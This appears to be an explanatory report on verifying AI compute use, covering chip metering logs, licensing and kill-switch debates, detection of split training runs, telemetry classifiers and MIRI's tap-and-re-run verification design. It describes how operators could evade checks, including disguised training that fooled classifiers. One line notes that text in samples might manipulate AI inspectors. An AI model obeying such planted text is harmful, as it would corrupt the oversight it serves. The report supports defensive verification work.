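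In the report's example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back.

| Event | Chip A's log | Chip B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 0 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

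The entries in chip A's log add up to 3,000, which is correct. If each chip had kept only a running total, B would have reported 3,000, and A would have added that to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. In a training run, where chips exchange results at every step, running totals would count the same work over and over.

An entry takes about 28 bytes, so a log for a million chips needs about 30 megabytes. That is small compared with the gigabytes that chips exchange in training. But sending the log over a network link of 800 gigabits per second would take 0.3 milliseconds, which would slow down a program that sends many short messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some parts of the network could summarize the counts for groups of chips.

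A chip may also keep calculating while it sends a long stream of data, so the last part of the stream reflects work not yet in the log. The interlock can add an allowance for this work to the count in advance and stop the stream if the chip exceeds the allowance. The resulting error does not build up, because the receiver replaces old counts instead of adding to them.

Data from outside the cluster are the main loophole. A developer could train a model up to the compute limit, save it, and load it into a fresh cluster disguised as training data. Petrie and Aarne propose recording the amount of incoming data and a hash, a short code that identifies the exact contents. The developer would need either an auditor's confirmation that people had produced the data or proof that the data had existed for a minimum period. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP and the minimum period three months, a developer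 who wanted to reach 10^27 FLOP would need ten runs in a row and would have to wait more than two years in total between runs.

The log counts the operations that *could* have contributed to a result, so its total can be too high. If a chip served users for a month and then sent one batch of text to a training run, the log would include the whole month of work, unless the operator had restarted the chip first. The total can also be too low, because the log omits chips whose output the developer discarded. The European Commission counts the computing used to generate synthetic training texts that are later discarded, so a developer could not simply copy the log's total into a declaration. Since every restart sets the session count to zero, the verifier would also need a separate lifetime total for the site.

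The method also assumes that each interlock has an accurate count for its own chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting this count from performance counters, the chip's instructions or power use. Their log prevents double counting, but its total is only as accurate as those counts.

### How long would it take?

Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D", the third of four levels, meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The rating is Ansari's own judgement based on published work, not on an expert survey. A FlexHEG prototype measures power, but according to Ansari, nobody had built the security blocks or the full FlexHEG design by April 2026, or tested either against physical attack.

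Ansari bases the timeline on *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. Petrie's paper on firmware licensing cites the same report for its estimate of new hardware.

| What would take the time | Estimate | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing through a firmware update | 12 months, in the best case | Petrie's own estimate |
| New chips with more secure licensing | 2–4 years | Petrie, citing the CNAS report |
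| Development of on-chip mechanisms | 18 months–4 years | Ansari, citing the CNAS report |
| Widespread deployment after that | 4 more years | Ansari, citing the CNAS report |
| Adding FlexHEG to all leading chip designs | 1–4 years | Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate |
| Replacement of older chips in frontier development | 2.7–3.9 more years | Petrie and Aarne, from Epoch AI's data on Nvidia |
| FlexHEG by retrofit or firmware, if integration is easy | 2–4 years | Petrie and Aarne's own estimate |

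These figures are not fully independent, because Aarne co-wrote both the CNAS report and the FlexHEG report, and Petrie wrote or co-wrote most of the designs. None of them is a chipmaker's schedule, and Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia does not publish how long its designs take.

Ansari's two periods total five and a half to eight years, so a project begun in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari worries that this may be too late, because it is easiest to impose a meter while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. In Ansari's scenarios, the leverage from that concentration erodes sometime between 2032 and 2036. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres now under construction.

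How quickly older chips become a small share of total capacity depends on how fast that capacity grows. If the total capacity of all chips sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and every new chip has a meter, chips without one will make up 8% of the total after 2.7 years. If it grows 1.5-fold a year, they will still make up a third. In both cases the old chips will still exist. They may no longer matter to a company competing at the frontier, but they matter for a rule with a fixed threshold, such as the European one, which 10,000 H100s can reach in about a month.

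### Chips already sold and chips from other makers

A firmware update could reach chips that are already in use. Petrie concludes from Nvidia's product documents that the H100 has most of what offline licensing needs. The chip accepts only signed firmware and can block a return to older versions, although it is not clear how much secure memory is left for recording licences. The owner would still have to install the update. Governments could require this by law or as a condition for buying more chips, and Nvidia could make the warranty depend on it. A chip could then use a signed report to prove that it runs the new version. Smuggled chips would be the least likely to get the update, since their owners would have to agree to it.

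The other possibility is to add hardware. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising part to replace is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already fits its own network cards to systems of 72 linked Nvidia chips. But those chips exchange data with each other over NVLink, which bypasses the network card, so the card could at best meter them as a single unit. An attacker may also find it easier to disconnect an added part, or feed it false readings, than to alter something inside the chip. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a third party could develop a working system for $10 million to $100 million, and that a tamper-evident enclosure for existing data centres could be ready in one to three years.

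Metering chips from other makers is a problem of trust as well as engineering. Only Huawei can sign firmware for its Ascend chips, so a rival government would be relying on a Chinese company to meter Chinese computing. China would have the same worry about Nvidia. An external interlock would help because it can treat the AI chip as a black box and needs less information from the manufacturer. For the guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest buying three from different manufacturers, giving all three the same instructions and accepting the majority's answer. This protects the count against one dishonest supplier, although more suppliers also mean more chances for sabotage.

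### Secrecy and misuse

Nvidia has opposed building kill switches into its chips. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because these would give hackers a way in.

This is a serious objection to offline licensing and security blocks. Whoever issues the licences can shut down a chip by withholding them, and a thief who stole the signing keys could unlock every chip that accepts them. If the issuer lost all its keys, the chips would stop for good. Petrie proposes keeping backup copies of the keys in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and making licences last for days so that a network failure does not stop work. Several governments could also share the authority to issue licences. If any three out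 of five had to sign each licence, one stolen key would be useless on its own, and it would take three governments refusing to sign to shut down the chips. Ansari notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no power to switch off a nuclear plant remotely, and expects many states to reject such a power over their computing.

A meter that only signs reports does not need an off-switch. The chip would keep working after a missed report, and the parties to the treaty would decide how to respond. This design cannot stop a violation as it happens, but it may be the only one that countries without their own chip industry would accept. It could even benefit them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that location reports can help owners prove that their chips have not gone to restricted buyers, and a signed count of operations could similarly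 help an honest developer prove compliance.

Secrecy is a particular problem for the guarantee processor, which works best if it can read everything in the chip's memory, including the weights of unreleased models. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes making the design fully open source so that every party can inspect it. Inspectors could then compare randomly chosen processors with the published design under a microscope. Owners could also pass the reports on themselves, which would let them read each one before it leaves the building if the reports are signed but not encrypted.

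Random numbers are an exception, because nobody can tell by looking whether a random-looking number is an encrypted secret. Petrie estimates that the security blocks in a chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of these numbers for each round of licences, and acknowledges that this may worry operators who keep their data centres off the internet. Incoming licences are less of a concern, since they can enter through a device that physically allows data to flow only one way.

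Owners might also fear that a later update could give the meter the power to restrict or disable the chip. The guarantee processor has to accept updates because AI methods change and security flaws come to light. Petrie and Aarne would require several parties to approve each update. They also consider building in a guaranteed minimum level of use that no update could take away, but nobody could then repair a security flaw in that fixed part without the owners' cooperation.

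## Does a count of operations reveal what was run?

Suppose a perfect meter shows that a site performed 10^25 operations last month. Its owner could have trained a model with 70 billion weights on 24 trillion tokens, at 6 operations per weight per token. Inference takes only 2 operations per weight per token, so the owner could instead have used a trained model of that size to process 71 trillion tokens for users. The operations could also have gone to a hundred research runs of 10^23 operations each, or to a very large climate simulation. Only the first use would produce a model at the European Union's threshold.

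Separate totals for each number format would help to identify some scientific simulations, which often need 64-bit numbers, but training and inference can use the same formats. Separate totals for training and inference would not be enough either, because inference that generates training text for a new model counts towards that model's European total. The verifier therefore also needs to know how the output was used.

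In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya lists rules that rival governments might agree on. Some don't involve quantities, such as deploying only approved models and banning certain uses. Cankaya expects that neither a model's total training operations nor the split between training and inference would be enough to verify these rules.

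### Runs split across sites or periods

If five sites split a training run of 1.1 × 10^25 operations equally, each performs 2.2 × 10^24. A verifier who looks at one site at a time will miss a model above the European threshold, even if every meter is accurate. The same thing can happen at a single site if the developer trains the model in five stages and the verifier treats each stage as a separate job. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of breaking up large bank transfers to avoid reporting rules.

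The remedy is to combine providers' records. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim suggested that cloud companies share information to identify customers who buy computing from several providers. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (2026), Seferis and Fist turn this idea into a procedure. Providers would report jobs above a threshold set well below the legal limit, for example 10^24 operations if the limit is 10^26. A central body would receive the reports with customer identifiers instead of names. It would add up each customer's jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined total or rate was too high, inspectors would examine the customer more closely.

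The rate limit would be low enough that training a model up to the legal limit would take at least three years. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, the rate limit would be about 10^18 operations per second, or the 16-bit peak of roughly 1,070 H100s. For the European threshold, it would be the peak of only about 107 H100s. The procedure would therefore refer many customers who only serve users. Seferis and Fist accept these false alarms because few companies can afford to train frontier models. However, far more companies can afford 107 H100s. Seferis and Fist argue for the procedure but do not test it on real job records.

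It can also fail, as they acknowledge, because parts of a run that exchange almost no data would look like unrelated jobs. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, synchronized its parts only once every 38 minutes, and concludes that such methods make split runs considerably more feasible. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) raises the concern that developers may no longer need one large, detectable cluster. The less data the parts exchange, the more a verifier has to rely on records of who ordered and paid for the computing.

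The logs that Petrie and Aarne would attach to data moving between chips could connect the parts of a run directly, but only if every site had the necessary hardware. Joining customer records needs little new technology. Seferis and Fist say the main obstacle is political, because governments would have to agree on a common procedure and a body to run it.

### Evidence that links operations to a purpose

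Four kinds of evidence could help a verifier find out what a site's operations were for. They differ in how much confidential information they expose.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud job and customer records | Who rented which chips, and for how long | Customers' identities and the scale of their projects |
| Telemetry (sensor readings from the chips) | The probable kind of work on each chip | Patterns of power, memory use and activity, which may reveal the type of model |
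| Captured network traffic | Which data entered and left a group of chips | All the traffic, or only hashes of it if the original data stay on site |
| Re-run samples of declared work | Whether the declared program and inputs produce the declared output | Weights, code and user data, but only to the computers that re-run the work |

Cloud records are the easiest to obtain. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that providers already record the hardware each customer requests and the hours it is in use, for billing. Customers can hardly alter those records, but they can more easily falsify names, addresses and payment details, so the paper suggests that providers vet large customers as banks vet high-risk ones, including by identifying the company's ultimate owners. Providers also monitor power and the traffic between servers, and some record how busy each chip's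 cores and memory are. By design, providers normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data.

The size of an order gives some indication of its purpose. Eight chips rented for three months are too few to train a frontier model. A customer who rents tens of thousands of linked chips for that long could be training one, but could also be serving millions of users, and the bill will look much the same in either case.

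These records work best when the provider has no stake in the result. Google and Meta run their own models on their own chips, so they would be reporting on themselves. Under an international agreement, a provider might also be helping its own government. Electricity meters could expose false chip-hours but not a false customer name. Ansari rates cloud records as ready to use now, but notes that they do not cover chips outside the cloud.

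### Can a classifier recognize training?

Telemetry can add evidence about what was run. The best-known experiments use data from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing cluster with Nvidia V100s. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released labelled recordings from 3,430 jobs, with seven readings from each GPU, including power, temperature and memory use. The task was to identify which of 26 neural networks a job was training from one minute of data. The best accuracy was 93% when the minute came from the middle of the job. It was 83% for the first minute, perhaps lower because different jobs load and prepare their data in similar ways.

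Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised the accuracy to just over 95%. They divided each recording into equal windows and gave the classifier the average or variation of each reading in each window, so it could use the whole job instead of one minute. The 3,430 jobs produced 19,481 recordings because many used several GPUs. The researchers appear to have split these recordings at random into training and test sets, without keeping those from the same job together. If so, the classifier may have been trained on near-copies of some test recordings, which would make the 95% too high.

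Ansari describes this result as 95% accuracy in identifying AI training. But every job in the labelled data was a training job, so the experiment did not test whether the classifier can distinguish training from inference or from a climate simulation. It does show that ordinary sensor readings can reveal which type of network a customer is training, and some companies would want to keep that secret.

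The power-cable experiment by Gargiulo and Kulp and a similar study of the chips' own sensors, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, examine whether chips were used for training. For a rule on training, that matters more than the number of operations they performed.

| Experiment | Data | What the classifier distinguished | Accuracy | Accuracy against an operator trying to mislead |
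|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | One-minute recordings from V100s | 26 networks, all in training | 93% | Not tested |
| Weiss and colleagues | 19,481 full recordings from the same cluster | Networks in training | Just over 95% | Not tested |
| *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, read once a second | Training and everything else | 98.2% | 92.2% on average for unfamiliar disguises; 43% for the hardest |
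| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one H200 | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% | At least 99% for three unfamiliar disguises; 48–88% for the hardest, or at least 98% with an extra rule |

The telemetry experiment included 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 others, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Rahman and Tajdari improved the disguises and the classifier in turn over five rounds. In the last round, they used knowledge of how the previous classifier worked to design the disguises, and up to 94% of the disguised training escaped it. After retraining on those disguises, the classifier caught all of them. A real verifier would not have examples of every disguise, so the results for unfamiliar disguises are more relevant. Disguised training on several GPUs at once was easier to catch, with detection rates of at least 99.6%.

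The largest machines in that experiment had eight GPUs, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip. Seferis and Fist had warned that the older public data sets do not represent frontier training. The new data sets are much closer to it in hardware and models, but nobody has shown that the same accuracy holds across thousands of chips working on one model.

A classifier with 98% accuracy still leaves a large error when a verifier uses it to divide a site's total operations between training and other uses. The telemetry classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of non-training periods as training. If a site performed 10^27 operations a year, all of them to serve users, errors at that rate would make it appear to have used 3 × 10^25 operations for training, three times the European threshold. A verifier could use such a result to decide where to look more closely, but not as proof of a violation.

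The usefulness of the telemetry method also depends on who controls the sensors. A cloud provider can read them without relying on its customer, so the method is suited to detecting customers who hide training from their provider. It is much less useful against an operator who owns the chips and can falsify the readings.

### Captured traffic and re-run samples

A verifier cannot learn from a classifier which model a chip was running or who received the output. Network traffic contains much of that information. A network tap, which copies the data passing through a cable, would record questions, answers and files on the link between a data centre and its users, and the intermediate results of calculations on the links between chips. Baker and colleagues want to verify that a cluster ran only the work its operator declared, and they list both the design of suitable taps and the analysis of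 their data as open problems.

Handing the traffic to a rival government would disclose trade secrets and private conversations. A tap can instead send the verifier only hashes of the data. A hash reveals almost nothing about the data, but if the verifier later asks for the data behind it, the operator cannot substitute a more innocent version, because that version's hash would not match.

The verifier can then have a trusted computer re-run a sample of the declared work. For inference, this means giving the declared model the recorded question and comparing the answers. For training, it means repeating a few steps from a saved copy of the model and comparing the new weights.

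Exact comparison is difficult because computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Cankaya proposes that operators record everything that affects the rounding: the chip model, the weights, the software, how they split the model across chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment during inference. With this information, another kind of processor can imitate the original chip's rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on a model with 4 billion weights, using software that is not yet optimized for speed.

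Sampling reduces the amount of work a verifier must re-run. In a year, a million H100s at 40% of their 16-bit peak perform about 1.2 × 10^28 operations. A secret training run of 10^25 operations, declared as something else, would be 0.08% of that. If the verifier chooses samples in proportion to the number of operations, about 3,700 samples would give a 95% chance of including at least one piece of the secret run. This calculation assumes that every re-run exposes a false declaration. It also covers only recorded work, since a verifier cannot sample a job that nobody declared or captured.

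Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually allow such checks without showing the data to any computer outside the operator's control. They prove mathematically that a calculation was correct and reveal nothing about its private inputs. One existing system needs 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could check about 11,000 requests a day at that speed. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day, if those checks found no violations, they would rule out a violation rate above 0.028% with 95% confidence. Nearly 5 million forbidden requests a day could still go undetected.

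### Inflated declarations

A successful re-run confirms that the declared program produces the declared output, but not that all of its operations were necessary. Under compute accounting, the operator gets credit for every operation in an accepted declaration. The 10,000 H100s in the earlier example had a declared training run of 2.5 × 10^25 operations. If a fifth of those operations were unnecessary and the chips had never performed them, 5 × 10^24 operations would be available for undeclared work, and the site's total would still match. Claiming credit twice for the same work would have a similar effect.

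Exact duplicates are easy to find because identical data have identical hashes. In other cases, the verifier has to examine the code and data to see whether each step contributes to the result and whether a standard program could do the same job with far less computing. Legitimate programs also recompute some results, so an agreement would have to define how much repetition is acceptable.

Random sampling also makes these checks practical. If the operator has to commit to a complete record before the verifier chooses which parts to examine, it cannot make only those parts look right. Baker and colleagues list tests for misleading code and data among the research problems that still need significant progress. Until such tests exist, a verifier should use re-running to check whether the declared work is real, and allow separately for the possibility that it is inflated.

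### MIRI's proposal for combining the evidence

Cankaya describes how hashes, sampling and re-running could work together in existing data centres, even if the two governments do not trust each other's chips. The system would work as follows:

1. Inspectors enclose a group of chips, perhaps a few hundred for inference, so that data can enter and leave only through monitored links.
2. A tap on each link sends hashes of all the traffic to the verifier. The operator receives the same hashes and checks that the tap has sent nothing else.
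3. The operator keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce them, and writes a log that links the traffic to declared jobs.
4. The verifier later chooses hashes at random, and the operator enters the matching data into an isolated set of computers at the same site.
5. The operator, the verifier and a third party each have their own trusted computer there. All three re-run the work and check it against the agreed rules.
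6. If the three agree, a short verdict leaves the room. It contains only the hashes in question unless there is a violation.

If the operator cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If a re-run gives a different answer, or the three computers disagree, the parties investigate. Both sides need to inspect only simple parts, such as glass splitters that copy a light signal and devices that let data flow only one way, and neither has to trust a complex chip made by the other. The verifier can also re-examine old records with better software, so an operator who cheats and passes today's tests could still be caught later.

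Training is harder to monitor this way than inference. The chips in a large training run exchange so much data that the enclosure might have to surround the whole cluster. Otherwise, the taps would have to handle the much faster links inside the cluster, probably by recording only random samples of the traffic. A hidden job could also keep its results inside the enclosure and leave no traffic to sample. Cankaya would therefore add compute accounting, and possibly memory tests that fill a machine with random data to show it has no room for anything else.

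The paper is a working draft whose readers are invited to find mistakes, and nobody has built the complete system. The system's target cost is below 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. An earlier estimate by Cankaya for the taps assumes that the traffic entering and leaving a data centre is at most about a hundred times what its users generate, but the actual mix of traffic is an open question. The system also depends on being able to explain nearly all outgoing traffic from the recorded inputs, which may be difficult because much of that traffic is unrelated to AI calculations.

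The enclosure would have to stop data from escaping by radio, sound or the power lines. Cankaya thinks that limiting leaks to less than a thousand bits per second is much more realistic than stopping them completely, but the proposed jamming equipment still needs to be demonstrated. The isolated computers need stricter protection because they process weights and user data, and some of them belong to the verifier. To check compliance with rules about how people use a model, AI inspectors would have to judge the contents of the samples, and text in the samples might manipulate the inspectors.

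A re-run can give the wrong answer because of a hidden job, but also because of a hardware fault when the operator is honest. The two governments would also have to agree in advance how much more the operator must reveal after a wrong answer.
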